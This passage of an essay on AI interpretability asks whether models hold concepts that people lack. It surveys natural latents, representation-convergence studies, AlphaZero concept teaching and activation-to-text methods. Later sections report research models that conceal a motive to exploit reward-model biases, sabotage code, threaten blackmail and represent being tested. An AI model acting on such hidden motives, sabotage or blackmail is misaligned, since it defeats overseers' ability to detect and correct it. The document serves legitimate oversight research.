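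Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

A latent that satisfies both conditions is a natural latent. Real cases usually satisfy them only approximately. Approximate redundancy means that the uncertainty left about Λ is below some small number ε whether we see only the first observation, H(Λ | X₁), or only the second, H(Λ | X₂).

Suppose Carol flips a biased coin 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times, without knowing the bias. The two batches are independent given the bias, so the bias satisfies mediation. Carol can also estimate the bias to within about three percentage points from either batch alone, so it roughly satisfies redundancy. The bias is therefore an approximate natural latent.

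The core of the proof is that any latent satisfying mediation must determine any latent satisfying redundancy. Suppose the two batches of flips always have the same majority, either heads or tails, and Bob explains the flips with a variable that satisfies mediation. The batches are independent once his variable is fixed, so if it did not determine the majority, one batch could come out mostly heads and the other mostly tails. That never happens, so Bob's variable must determine the majority, however strange it looks to Alice.

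In practice, the batches will sometimes disagree if the coin is nearly fair. Wentworth and Lorell calculate that if every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely, Carol will, after seeing one batch, have an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the other batch's majority (one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin flip). The theorem then guarantees that someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

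They also prove the converse, that without further assumptions about Bob, only a natural latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's latent. Bob could use the whole first batch as his latent, or the whole second batch, since either trivially satisfies mediation. For Alice's latent to be a function of his in both cases, it must be recoverable from either batch.

For oversight, Alice can stand for a person and Bob for a model. If her concept is a natural latent and the model's variables explain the same observations, those variables determine her concept. This means that a correct translation, in the sense of the vault example, exists for that concept, but it may be very long, and the theorem gives no method of finding it. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that two agents who want to communicate would still have to work out which words refer to which latents.

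Many concepts also fall outside the theorem, because some sets of observations have no natural latent. For example, whether the seventeenth flip came up heads is a clear question, but nobody can answer it from the second batch of flips. The location of a diamond normally has many effects, such as the weight on the pedestal and what an auditor finds next week. If a thief removes all but one of these traces, the theft, like the result of the seventeenth flip, can be learned from only one observation. The guarantee is therefore likely to fail for concealed thefts, where the owners need it most.

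The assumption that both agents make the same predictions is also a problem. An overseer is guaranteed that the model's concept is a function of hers, and so can be understood using variables she already has, only if she predicts the relevant observations as well as the model does. She has no such guarantee if the model is useful because it predicts things that people cannot.

The theorem also does not show that training leads networks to natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell argue for this only informally. A natural latent is the smallest variable that explains how the observations are related, so a system that can pass on only limited information would tend to use it. It is also the largest variable that each observation determines, so a system that has to cope with unreliable inputs would tend to track it. The evidence they cite that networks converge in practice comes from experiments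 that compare one network with another.

### Whether pictures and text lead to the same representation

The best-known of these experiments comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), by Minyoung Huh and colleagues. They proposed that as networks grow, they converge on the same representation of the world, even if some learn from pictures and others from text. To test this, they gave 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia to a vision model and the captions to a language model. For each picture, they listed the ten others with the most similar activations in the vision model. They did the same for its caption in the language model, then measured how much the two lists overlapped:

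score = (number of items on both lists) / 10

They averaged this over all the pictures to get a score. Unrelated models would score about 10/1,023, or 0.01. More capable language models tended to score higher, which suggested that they were coming to represent the world the way vision models do.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, argue that this evidence is much weaker than people have thought. With only 1,024 pictures, two models may give a picture the same nearest neighbours because the set contains nothing closer. If the set contains few vehicles, both models will match a car with a truck. In a larger set, the car's nearest neighbours may be cars photographed from the same angle in the vision model, and captions about the same make of car in the language model. Koepke and colleagues tested a vision model and a language model whose score fell from 0.135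 on the original set to 0.008 when neighbours could come from 15 million pictures. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept their scores as the set grew.

The agreement between vision and language models held up only when the lists of neighbours grew in proportion to the set, to 1 percent of it, or 150,000 neighbours out of 15 million. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the models share broad categories but arrange the details within each category differently. Neither stronger language models nor richer captions removed the difference.

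Size can also inflate similarity scores. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that some scores rise with the number of activations in each layer, even for random data. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper models get more chances at a lucky one. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to their pictures, and recompute the final score many times. They call τ the score that only about 5 percent of the shuffled versions exceed, and define

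calibrated score = (observed score − τ) / (1 − τ),

or zero if this is negative.

Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. One common measure compares the whole pattern of similarities among the pictures with the whole pattern among the captions. The correction lowered this measure's correlation with the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For the overlap between lists of neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models increasingly agree about which things are near each other but not about the distances between them. Koepke and colleagues doubt that much fine-grained agreement remains, because ten neighbours out of 1,024 is still a coarse test.

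Researchers also disagree about whether the trend continues in newer models. Koepke and colleagues found that it levelled off. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, tested 21 language models and found a stronger trend with better captions. With the short, noisy Wikipedia captions, the correlation between a model's score on a general knowledge test and its agreement with a vision model was 0.46. With detailed captions written by people, it was 0.66, and it was still 0.59 after another model had cut those captions to a tenth of their length. So the trend may be real but hard to see in poor data. Agreement remains modest even on the better captions, where the best pairs of vision and language models scored a little above 0.3, while two models of the same kind reached about 0.5.

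Herbst and colleagues also found that agreement with vision models rose with performance on science questions but had no significant correlation with performance on mathematical word problems. They suggest that mathematical reasoning relies less on knowledge that pictures contain. This limits what the experiments can show about alien concepts, because overseers may most need to read knowledge about things that can't be photographed, such as plans, software or some physics.

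Other work from 2026 examines whether to expect full convergence. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, models trained separately on different kinds of data learn the same representation up to a rotation. Both kinds of data must show the same underlying world, and the training must pair examples in a way that reflects the same states of that world. The paper reports that predicting the next word is a very inefficient way to reach this agreement. Its own 109-million-weight text model agreed with vision models more closely than language models 660 times larger did. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) argue in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* that the mismatch between existing vision and language representations comes from the data, and that larger models will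 not remove it. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) note in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the original hypothesis claims a much stronger kind of agreement than overlapping neighbours can establish.

### Whether models that agree with each other agree with people

None of these scores directly measures agreement with people. Two models may agree because both learned from photographs people chose to take and sentences people chose to write, in which case they probably share many human concepts too. But models can also share something people lack, such as the faint image patterns that Ilyas and colleagues studied.

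Two models can also have overlapping neighbours but different concepts. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that researchers may mistake spurious correlations for shared representation if they have no independent way to establish what an internal state represents. For example, a network that tracks pneumonia and one that tracks "pneumonia, or came from the portable scanner" could group a test set of X-rays the same way if every X-ray in it from the portable scanner showed pneumonia.

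*Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) compares models with people, using pictures with several matching captions and captions with several matching pictures. It concludes that what vision and language models have in common reflects subtle distinctions in human judgements. This is more encouraging than Koepke and colleagues' result, but agreement with people about which caption suits a picture need not extend to subjects on which people have no judgements.

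For some years, vision models came to resemble primate vision more closely as they became more accurate. In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025), Drew Linsley, Pinyuan Feng and Thomas Serre found on three benchmarks of perception and neural responses that this resemblance has levelled off, and in some cases declined, as models have reached human or superhuman accuracy. They suggest that the best models may be using visual strategies that primates do not.

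This looks like the second fall on Olah's curve, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model can process images differently from a primate brain and still use concepts that people could learn. But the result does show that models can become more accurate without becoming more like people. Taken with the other comparisons, it suggests that agreement between models is reasonable evidence that they share human concepts for broad categories of visible things, but poor evidence for fine distinctions or subjects where models have learned more than people.

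### Whether larger models are easier to interpret

If larger models have clearer concepts, people should find the parts of those models easier to understand. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested this with more than 1,900 online participants and nine image classifiers. The classifiers had between 6.8 million and 89 million weights, and their training sets contained between about one million and 400 million images. In each trial, a participant saw nine pictures that strongly activated a unit in a classifier and nine that activated it least, then chose which of two new pictures activated the unit more strongly.

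Participants shown ordinary photographs as examples were right about 80 percent of the time on every network, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They did no better on larger networks or on networks trained with more data, and slightly worse on the newest designs than on GoogLeNet, the oldest network in the test. Networks whose decisions resembled people's were no easier to interpret. Participants did much worse when Zimmermann and colleagues made the task harder by choosing new pictures with less extreme activations.

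GoogLeNet is another name for InceptionV1, the network that Olah had found clearer than AlexNet. The two findings are compatible if interpretability rose between AlexNet and GoogLeNet and then stopped rising. But Zimmermann and colleagues point out that researchers had developed a popular interpretability tool mainly on GoogLeNet. The tool generates artificial pictures to show what a unit responds to, and Olah may have found GoogLeNet clearer partly because the tool was made for it. The test with ordinary photographs avoids this problem, and its results count against a steady rise towards human level, at least for single units.

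The participants' confusion is weak evidence that the later networks have alien concepts, since a unit that mixes familiar concepts, such as car wheels and cat faces, would also confuse people.

A similar uncertainty affects work on language models. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues had GPT-4 explain each of the 307,200 neurons, or single units, in GPT-2, a 2019 model. GPT-4 read passages of text with the neuron's activation on each word and wrote a short explanation. It then predicted the neuron's activations from the explanation alone. The score measured how closely the predictions matched the real activations, with 1 for a perfect match.

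The vast majority of explanations scored poorly, according to OpenAI's summary. Just over 1,000 neurons, or about one in 300, had explanations that scored at least 0.8, and most of these neurons were not very interesting. The method also did worse on larger models, possibly because later layers are harder to explain.

OpenAI's researchers gave several possible reasons for low scores, including that a neuron might represent many concepts at once or might represent "single concepts that humans don't understand or have words for". Either would produce a low score, so the score alone can't distinguish between them. Some of their other results suggest that the method was often at fault. Scores rose when a more capable model wrote the explanations, and people wrote better explanations than GPT-4 did. Scores also rose when the researchers trained the network with a different activation function,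 the simple formula that each neuron applies to its input. Such a small change is unlikely to have made alien concepts human, so it probably separated familiar concepts better.

High scores are not very reassuring either. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the explanations in which GPT-4 was most confident. It found high error rates when it checked whether each neuron became active on all the text that fitted its explanation and on no other text. It also checked whether the neurons affected the model's behaviour as they should if they represented the concepts, and found little or no such effect. Some of the neurons that researchers had counted as explained therefore probably weren't.

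Researchers have since moved from single neurons to the features that sparse autoencoders extract, but the same question remains open. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT-4* reports that many of the extracted features became active with no clear pattern, or in cases unrelated to the concept they usually seemed to represent. When the researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction of them, GPT-4 performed only as well as a model trained with about a tenth as much computing power. The autoencoder had evidently missed a great deal that the model uses. The missing part might contain alien concepts, or many familiar ones that the autoencoder failed to separate.

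A researcher could begin to distinguish these possibilities by checking whether an unexplained feature reappears when she uses a different extraction method or retrains the model from scratch. If it does not, it may be an accident of the method. If it does, and altering it changes the model's behaviour in a consistent way, she can ask specialists to study examples and predict when the feature will be active. A feature that passes the earlier checks but baffles the specialists at first would be a good candidate for an alien concept. Low explanation scores alone do not show that a model has alien concepts.

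### Detecting a missing concept

An overseer might also suspect that she lacks a concept when her existing concepts don't fit together as she expects. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a traveller who believes that the Earth is flat and navigates by her distances from the North and South Poles. She expects one distance to grow whenever the other shrinks, but when she dives into the ocean, she gets closer to both poles at once. Her expectation fails because she has no concept of depth below the surface of a round planet.

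To detect such cases in a network, Parisini and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder on its activations and compare the resulting features with concepts that people have chosen. Let Z be the similarity between two known concepts, from −1 to 1, and let S₁ and S₂ be the similarity of each known concept to some unnamed feature. The three are frustrated if

sign(Z) ≠ sign(S₁ × S₂).

For the traveller, Z is negative because the two distances normally move in opposite directions. Depth reduces both, so S₁ and S₂ are both negative and their product is positive. If S₁ were −0.6 and S₂ were −0.5, the size of the frustration would be 0.3. The method searches for the unnamed feature that makes this number largest.

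Ordinary geometric similarity did not detect frustration in the experiments. Detecting it required giving more weight to activation differences that affect the answer to a particular task, especially when a classifier is close to undecided. With this weighting, simulations of a round Earth showed more frustration than simulations of a flat one.

They then tried the method on real data. One task was to recognise sarcasm in 28,000 news headlines. The known concepts were positive and negative sentiment, which tend to exclude each other, and the researchers held back a third concept, the intensity of the sentiment, which goes with both. The other task was to tell gulls from terns in photographs, and here they held back wing pattern. In both tasks, frustration between the two known concepts fell when the researchers added the third.

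The idea is attractive for oversight because the overseer does not need labelled examples of the missing concept. But the missing concepts in the real tasks were human ones, which the researchers had chosen because they created frustration. The effects were also barely statistically significant, with p = 0.0488 in each task.

Frustration is an unreliable sign of an alien concept. A hidden concept that is unrelated to the known ones, or fits neatly with them, produces no frustration, however much the model relies on it. An autoencoder that mixes several familiar concepts into one feature could also produce frustration when no concept is missing, particularly since the method searches for the worst case among many features. Even when a concept is missing, the overseer would learn from frustration only that something is wrong with the known concepts, and would still have to work out what the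 missing one is.

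## Experiments in learning and translating a model's concepts

An overseer who suspects that a model uses a concept she lacks could try to learn it from the model or translate the model's activations into words she already has. Researchers have tried both. People who learn to do something they couldn't do before may have acquired a new concept. Translation will produce an answer whether or not any existing word fits, so it may replace an alien concept with the nearest familiar one.

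### Grandmasters learning from AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, and became stronger than any human player. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues (2022) nevertheless found that probes could recover a wide range of human chess concepts from its activations. This is good evidence that a system can arrive at human concepts without learning from people, at least in a game where people have spent centuries finding out what works.

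Other chess networks may move away from human concepts in their later layers. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a network with 270 million weights that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 percent accuracy, but its deeper layers did so with only 50 to 65 percent. Lomasov and colleagues describe the deeper representations as alien, but these layers may encode the same concepts in a form that is harder to read, or may have dropped information the network no longer needs to choose a move.

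Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, went looking for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack, and then tried to teach them to four grandmasters. They assumed that each concept corresponds to a direction in the activations, given by a list of numbers v. To find candidates without human labels, they used the way AlphaZero chooses a move. It explores many possible continuations and settles on the line it prefers. Let zₜ⁺ be the activations t moves into the preferred line, and zₜ⁻ the activations at the same point in a worse one. The researchers searched for a v with few nonzero entries such that

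v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ for every t.

In words, whatever v measures is at least as high throughout the preferred line as in the worse one. They reversed the inequality to find things AlphaZero was trying to avoid. They compared the preferred line with several worse ones that branched off at different moves, because many unrelated vectors would separate a single pair. They also chose positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, which favoured concepts AlphaZero had learned late in its training.

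Many of the resulting vectors represented familiar concepts or applied to only one position, so the researchers used two filters. The first kept concepts that another network could learn. For each concept, the researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20 percent of the positions illustrating it. They trained this version to copy the final version's choices in some of those positions and tested it on the others. They then compared its progress with the progress of a copy trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6 percent of the candidates.

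The second filter was for novelty. The researchers ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network, and worked out a set of basic directions that described the activations in each. Then they tried to rebuild each concept vector from a limited number of these directions:

novelty = (error using human games) − (error using AlphaZero's games).

They kept a concept only if its score was positive however many directions they allowed, which removed 27.1 percent of the remaining candidates. At these rates, fewer than 18 of every 1,000 candidates would survive both filters. A positive score means that AlphaZero's games are better material for building the concept than human games. It can't prove people lack the concept, because a player may understand an idea that rarely comes up in her games.

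The four grandmasters were current or former world champions. Each first tried to find AlphaZero's move in four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers never named or described a concept, or told the players which puzzles shared one.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
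|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25 percent to 47 percent. They improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed level on three and did worse on two, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12 for this average, but these counts imply at least 0.3 if we treat the concepts as thirteen separate measurements, so the gain is less certain than they report.

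The study also had no comparison group. The second set of puzzles may have been easier for some concepts, since the researchers divided them at random and each player saw only a few. The lessons may also have taught the players to look for strange moves in general. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they point out that players at this level already look for non-obvious ideas. They call the result a proof of concept.

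One of the puzzles illustrates what the players were learning. The grandmaster moved a bishop straight to e3, a natural way to develop the piece. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, where Black could chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated it to e3. The detour takes an extra move, but the advanced pawn leaves Black's king exposed. A few moves later, AlphaZero gave up its queen for a knight and a bishop, which players normally consider a bad trade. Here the trade gives White the better position, but only because Black's pawn has advanced; otherwise White would be lost. This grandmaster solved none of the first four puzzles for the concept and two of the four new ones.

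It is unclear what these puzzles have in common. Schut and colleagues tentatively describe the concept as using tactical threats for long-term ends, and warn that their descriptions may not capture it fully. The grandmasters seem to have learned something they could apply to new positions, but neither they nor the researchers could say exactly what it was. If having a concept requires reasoning with it as well as applying it, the grandmasters may have acquired only part of this one.

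The method could reveal an alien concept, because the candidates came from AlphaZero's own choices and the lessons didn't depend on words. It probably provides the best evidence so far that people can learn some of a superhuman system's concepts. That fits Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Explanatory Optimism, but it doesn't test the principle where it is most likely to fail, because the teachability filter removes the hardest cases. The filter kept only concepts that an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn from a small set of examples, and this student had the same design as its teacher and already understood chess. The grandmasters would never have seen a concept that was too hard for the student, that made sense only after a long series of other concepts, or that AlphaZero doesn't encode as a single direction.

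Another advantage of chess is that the researchers could count AlphaZero's move as correct, because AlphaZero is demonstrably stronger than any person. An overseer who wanted a model to teach her which of its plans are dangerous could not measure her progress by whether she agreed with the model.

### Unfamiliar cues in X-rays and proteins

In medicine and biology, experiments and records sometimes provide a check that doesn't depend on the model. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images. On chest X-rays the networks scored between 0.91 and 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Radiologists cannot do this, and nobody knew what the networks were using.

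The researchers found that differences in patients' body mass index or diseases could explain very little of the networks' success. The networks also still did well when the researchers cropped the images, added noise or filtered out much of the detail, so the cue did not seem to be confined to one part of the body or one level of detail.

The networks predicted a human category, which the training labels supplied, but people had no concept of whatever in the image made the prediction possible. The researchers investigated mostly by changing the images and seeing how the score changed. The results ruled out some explanations but did not provide one.

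*Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays and mitigating these factors reduces underdiagnosis bias* (Lotter, 2024) later offered a partial explanation. It found that technical differences in how hospitals take and process the images influence the networks' predictions. Some of the cue may therefore resemble the portable scanner in the pneumonia example. Radiographers understand such differences, but a doctor reading an X-ray has no reason to connect them with race. Lotter thinks many other factors probably contribute, so some of the cue may still be unfamiliar.

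Protein models provide more promising candidates. ESM-2 is a language model trained on the amino acid sequences of proteins. *InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) used sparse autoencoders to extract features from ESM-2 and compared them with biologists' labels for known proteins, such as "binding site". Up to 2,548 features in a single layer closely matched a known label, compared with at most 46 of the layer's individual neurons.

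Other features responded consistently to proteins but matched no existing label. Some may represent properties that biologists haven't discovered. But a feature can also lack a match because the database is incomplete, and Simon and Zou showed that features could help fill in missing labels. To interpret the unmatched features, they had a language model describe what the relevant proteins had in common and tested whether its descriptions predicted each feature's response to other proteins. Successful predictions can show that existing words describe a feature well, but when a description fails, the reason is as unclear as it was for GPT-2's neurons.

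Looking inside ESM-2 therefore gave biologists a list of unexplained features to investigate. They can alter the part of a protein that activates one of these features and see in the laboratory what changes. If they discover a new kind of site that way, they will have learned a concept from the model and confirmed it independently of the model.

### Inventing words and learning by conversation

If biologists confirmed a new kind of site, they would name it. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim think that people will often have to name new concepts to understand AI. They argue that interpretability is partly a problem of communication. People need words for machine concepts that they want to learn or control, and for human concepts that machines don't quite share. A useful new word must be general enough to use in many situations and specific enough to say something precise. A separate word for every pattern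 of activations would be too specific, and "computation" would be too general.

They also showed how to add a word to a language model. The model stores a list of numbers for each word in its vocabulary. The researchers added an invented word with its own list and trained only that list on examples of the concept. In their first demonstrations, one new word controlled the length of the model's answers and another made its answers more varied. Since nothing else in the model changes, a new word can only bring out abilities the model already has.

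Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) developed the method in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. They trained new words for concepts such as flattery and incorrect answers, then asked the model what each word meant. For the word trained on incorrect answers, the model described answers that were not complete, coherent or meaningful. To check whether such descriptions were accurate, they devised a "plug-in" test. They replaced the new word in the request with the model's description and measured whether the model's answers still showed the concept.

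Some descriptions passed the plug-in test for reasons that people could not follow. The researchers call these "machine-only synonyms", words that people see as unrelated but that have a similar effect on the model. In one case, the word "lack" made a model answer briefly. The substitution worked, but a person who read that the invented word meant "lack" would learn nothing from it. The plug-in test therefore shows that a description works on the model, but checking whether people understand it requires a separate test.

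These synonyms are evidence that a model can use an English word in a way that no English speaker does. But people chose the concepts in the experiments and illustrated them with examples they could already recognise, so the experiments are mainly about teaching human concepts to a machine. Teaching a machine's concepts to people would require a word for something that people can't yet recognise, such as one of AlphaZero's vectors, and evidence that people who learned the word could use it correctly in new cases.

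A word alone may not be enough to teach a difficult concept, and a fixed set of examples can't adapt to a student who is confused. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that language models should teach people in conversation. The model would keep track of what the student understands and choose its explanations accordingly. It could supply the intermediate steps that the physicist in the year 500 would need, and the student could ask about any step that confused her. This might teach people some concepts that no set of puzzles could.

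The teacher may mislead the student. Kim and colleagues recognise this risk and say their approach is less suitable for high-stakes safety work with models that may be deceptive. A teacher could also mislead without intending to, as the human simulator does, if developers reward it when students say they understand. The student would then learn a neat but wrong concept and have no reason to doubt it.

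Kim and colleagues also point out that the method is hard to evaluate because the student's replies shape the lesson. Two people may learn different things from the same model because they asked different questions. One remedy is to test students on cases that the teacher hasn't discussed, as Schut and colleagues did. A student who has learned the concept should predict the model's behaviour better than before. But a deceptive teacher could explain its ordinary behaviour accurately and leave out the rare case that matters.

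### Turning activations into sentences

Other researchers have tried to translate activations directly. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of the language model they want to study. They train the first, the verbalizer, to write a few short paragraphs about a single list of activations. They train the second, the reconstructor, to recreate the original activations from those paragraphs alone. If the text leaves out important information, the reconstruction should be less accurate.

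The reconstruction score is

1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared distance from the mean activations).

A reconstructor that always output the mean would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. In the Anthropic team's experiments, finished systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8. The score doesn't use human labels, so the method, unlike a probe, can describe things nobody thought to ask about.

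However, the text could score well without being true or even readable, because the two copies could develop a private code. To discourage this, the researchers first trained the verbalizer to imitate summaries by another Claude model, which was asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking about as it read a passage. They also penalised the verbalizer for departing too far from normal language. In some early runs without the initial training, the text became garbled while the score improved.

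To check the finished systems for hidden codes, the researchers paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their order or translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the useful information lay in the ordinary meaning of the text. But this is partly because the researchers prevented the systems from moving away from human language. The garbled runs suggest that human language is not the best code for describing activations, though they don't show that the missing information involves alien concepts.

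The explanations have helped people find real problems. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The explanations showed that the model was representing the user as a native speaker of that language long before it started writing in it. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples paired a translated question with an untranslated answer, and they later found such examples.

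The researchers could also edit an explanation and see whether the model's behaviour changed. In one test, they asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but a hidden instruction said that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model gave even numbers. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations and had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations. When they added the difference between the two to the model's own activations, the model gave odd numbers more often. This is evidence that the explanations described something the model was using. However, the original behaviour was fragile and did not seem to occur in the public version of the model.

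A harder test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. Researchers had trained it on invented documents about an Oxford study that supposedly found 52 biases in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of these biases and conceal that it was doing so. An AI auditor had to discover the motive behind the model's odd behaviour. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that auditors with the new method succeeded 12 to 15 percent of the time without seeing the training data, compared with less than 3 percent for auditors with other tools.

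This is a large relative improvement, although most audits still failed. The explanations mainly helped auditors connect the odd behaviours to their common cause and did not significantly increase the number of behaviours they found. The result also depended on the layer. Explanations from a later layer often mentioned particular biases but never the idea of reward model bias.

The verbalizer began as a copy of the model under investigation, so it already contained information about the fictional study. This can help an overseer, because a translator that shares a model's concepts may identify them when people would not. But the overseer can't easily tell whether the verbalizer is reading a concept from the activations or adding information it already contained. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that it could make inferences that go beyond the activations.

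The method also suggests that Claude often represents that it is being tested without mentioning it. In a test of whether the model would take destructive actions while coding, explanations showed signs of this in 16 percent of cases, although the model never mentioned being tested. The figure was 26 percent on a popular set of coding problems and less than 1 percent in ordinary conversations. Nobody can check these figures against what the model represented, so to check the measure the researchers made the test prompts more realistic or altered activations associated with being tested. The measure generally moved in the expected direction. They consider it useful for comparing situations but don't claim that 26 percent is the true rate.

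Some statements in the explanations are false. An explanation may quote a sentence that isn't in the text the model was reading. When the text was about Korean historical records, one explanation named a source that the text never mentioned. Such errors are common, and their rate stayed roughly constant during training. Statements were more often true if they were about the general theme rather than details, or if they recurred in the explanations for several neighbouring words. On average, removing a true statement damaged the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether an individual statement was true.

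People can detect these errors by reading the original text, but they can't use it to check a statement that a model "is thinking about how to mislead the grader", which is the kind of statement they most want to rely on. The researchers therefore treat the explanations as hypotheses and look for independent evidence before accepting them, which seems right for any fitted translation.

The verbalizer might describe an alien concept with a long paraphrase in familiar words, which an expert could perhaps use as a starting point. More probably, it would name a related human concept, and the reconstruction would be slightly worse. It might also find a phrase that identifies the concept to the reconstructor but means nothing to people, as "lack" did. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that a model may be unable to put some information into words. For instance, a model with a hidden trigger for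 bad behaviour may be unable to describe the trigger even when other methods can detect it.

The reconstruction score might not reveal the omission, because a concept can matter a great deal to a model's behaviour and still account for very little of the variation in its activations. If the alien concept accounted for a thousandth of that variation, describing it perfectly could raise the score only from 0.700 to 0.701.

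### Words a model is ready to use

A second Anthropic study provides a striking example of this. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for patterns that a model is ready to put into words, even if it is not about to say them. They imagine nudging the activations slightly at one layer and ask how the nudge would change the model's chances of producing each word, immediately or later in the text. They average this effect over 1,000 passages, because they want to know what a pattern generally disposes the model to say and not what it happens to do in one passage. The average effect is a matrix J, called a Jacobian after the mathematical term for such a table of effects. For activations h, the method scores every word in the model's vocabulary by computing

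W · norm(J h),

where "norm" rescales the numbers and W is the matrix that the model itself uses to turn its final activations into word scores. The researchers call the method the Jacobian lens. It returns a ranked list of words, and each word corresponds to a pattern that they can also add or remove.

When the model completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", it answers "8" without writing "spider", but the lens shows "spider" partway through the computation. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed to "6". In another test, they replaced "France" with "China", and the model's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency all changed to match. These patterns are therefore part of the model's reasoning, and several different computations can use the same one.

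About 25 of the patterns are meaningfully active at any one time, and together they never account for more than 10 percent of the variation in the model's activations. The researchers divided the model's representation of a concept, such as a particular sport, into the part made of these patterns and the rest. The first part contained only 6 or 7 percent of the variation. But when they replaced it with the corresponding part of another concept, the new concept appeared among the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials. Replacing the other part, which contained more than 90 percent of the variation, had this effect in 5 percent of trials.

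In Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), researchers removed the most active of these patterns throughout a text. The model still wrote fluently, and it judged sentiment and found facts in a passage about as well as before, but its performance on multi-step problems fell almost to zero. This is encouraging for overseers worried about elaborate plans, because it will be harder for a model that needs these patterns for reasoning to plan without the lens detecting anything.

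But the model can do a lot without these patterns. When the researchers gave it a passage in Spanish and replaced the "Spanish" pattern with "French", it said the language was French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author who wrote in it. When asked only to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. It had another representation of the language that the lens did not capture and the swap did not affect. A model that had practised a harmful behaviour often enough might similarly carry it out while leaving little trace in these patterns.

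This hidden processing need not be alien. Spanish is a familiar concept, and so is the number of characters in a line, which models also track but make available in these patterns only when a task calls for it. The 90 percent or more that lies outside the lens may be mostly grammar and similar routine information, but we can't tell from the lens how much of it people would understand.

In a version of Claude that researchers had trained to sabotage code, the lens showed "secretly" and "fraud" at the start of ordinary coding answers. In a test designed to tempt Claude Sonnet 4.5 into blackmail, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything, and the model behaved well. When the researchers removed the patterns for these and related words, it sometimes threatened blackmail. In this case, the human words were close enough to the model's own representations for people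 to predict that removing the patterns might change its behavior.

Its protein example is more relevant to alien concepts. When the model was given a protein as a string of letters, which most people could not interpret, the lens showed a word for the protein's biological function. The lens made the string readable by finding a familiar concept that the model connected with it. If the model had instead detected something that biologists have no concept of, the lens would still have returned a list of words, but they would only be words that the alien concept tended to make the model say. An expert might realize from them that something was there, but she could not learn from them what it was.

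Anthropic invited outside researchers to comment, and published their responses as Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Much of the commentary concerns consciousness, but Neel Nanda, who leads a language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, focuses on whether the method works. He reproduced the central results on Qwen 3.6 27B, another developer's model, and finds the evidence for a working memory inside models compelling. He also reports early evidence of patterns that correspond to Chinese characters for "what does this mean" and seem to help the model process ambiguous sentences. Such patterns are evidently more than labels for the text's topic.

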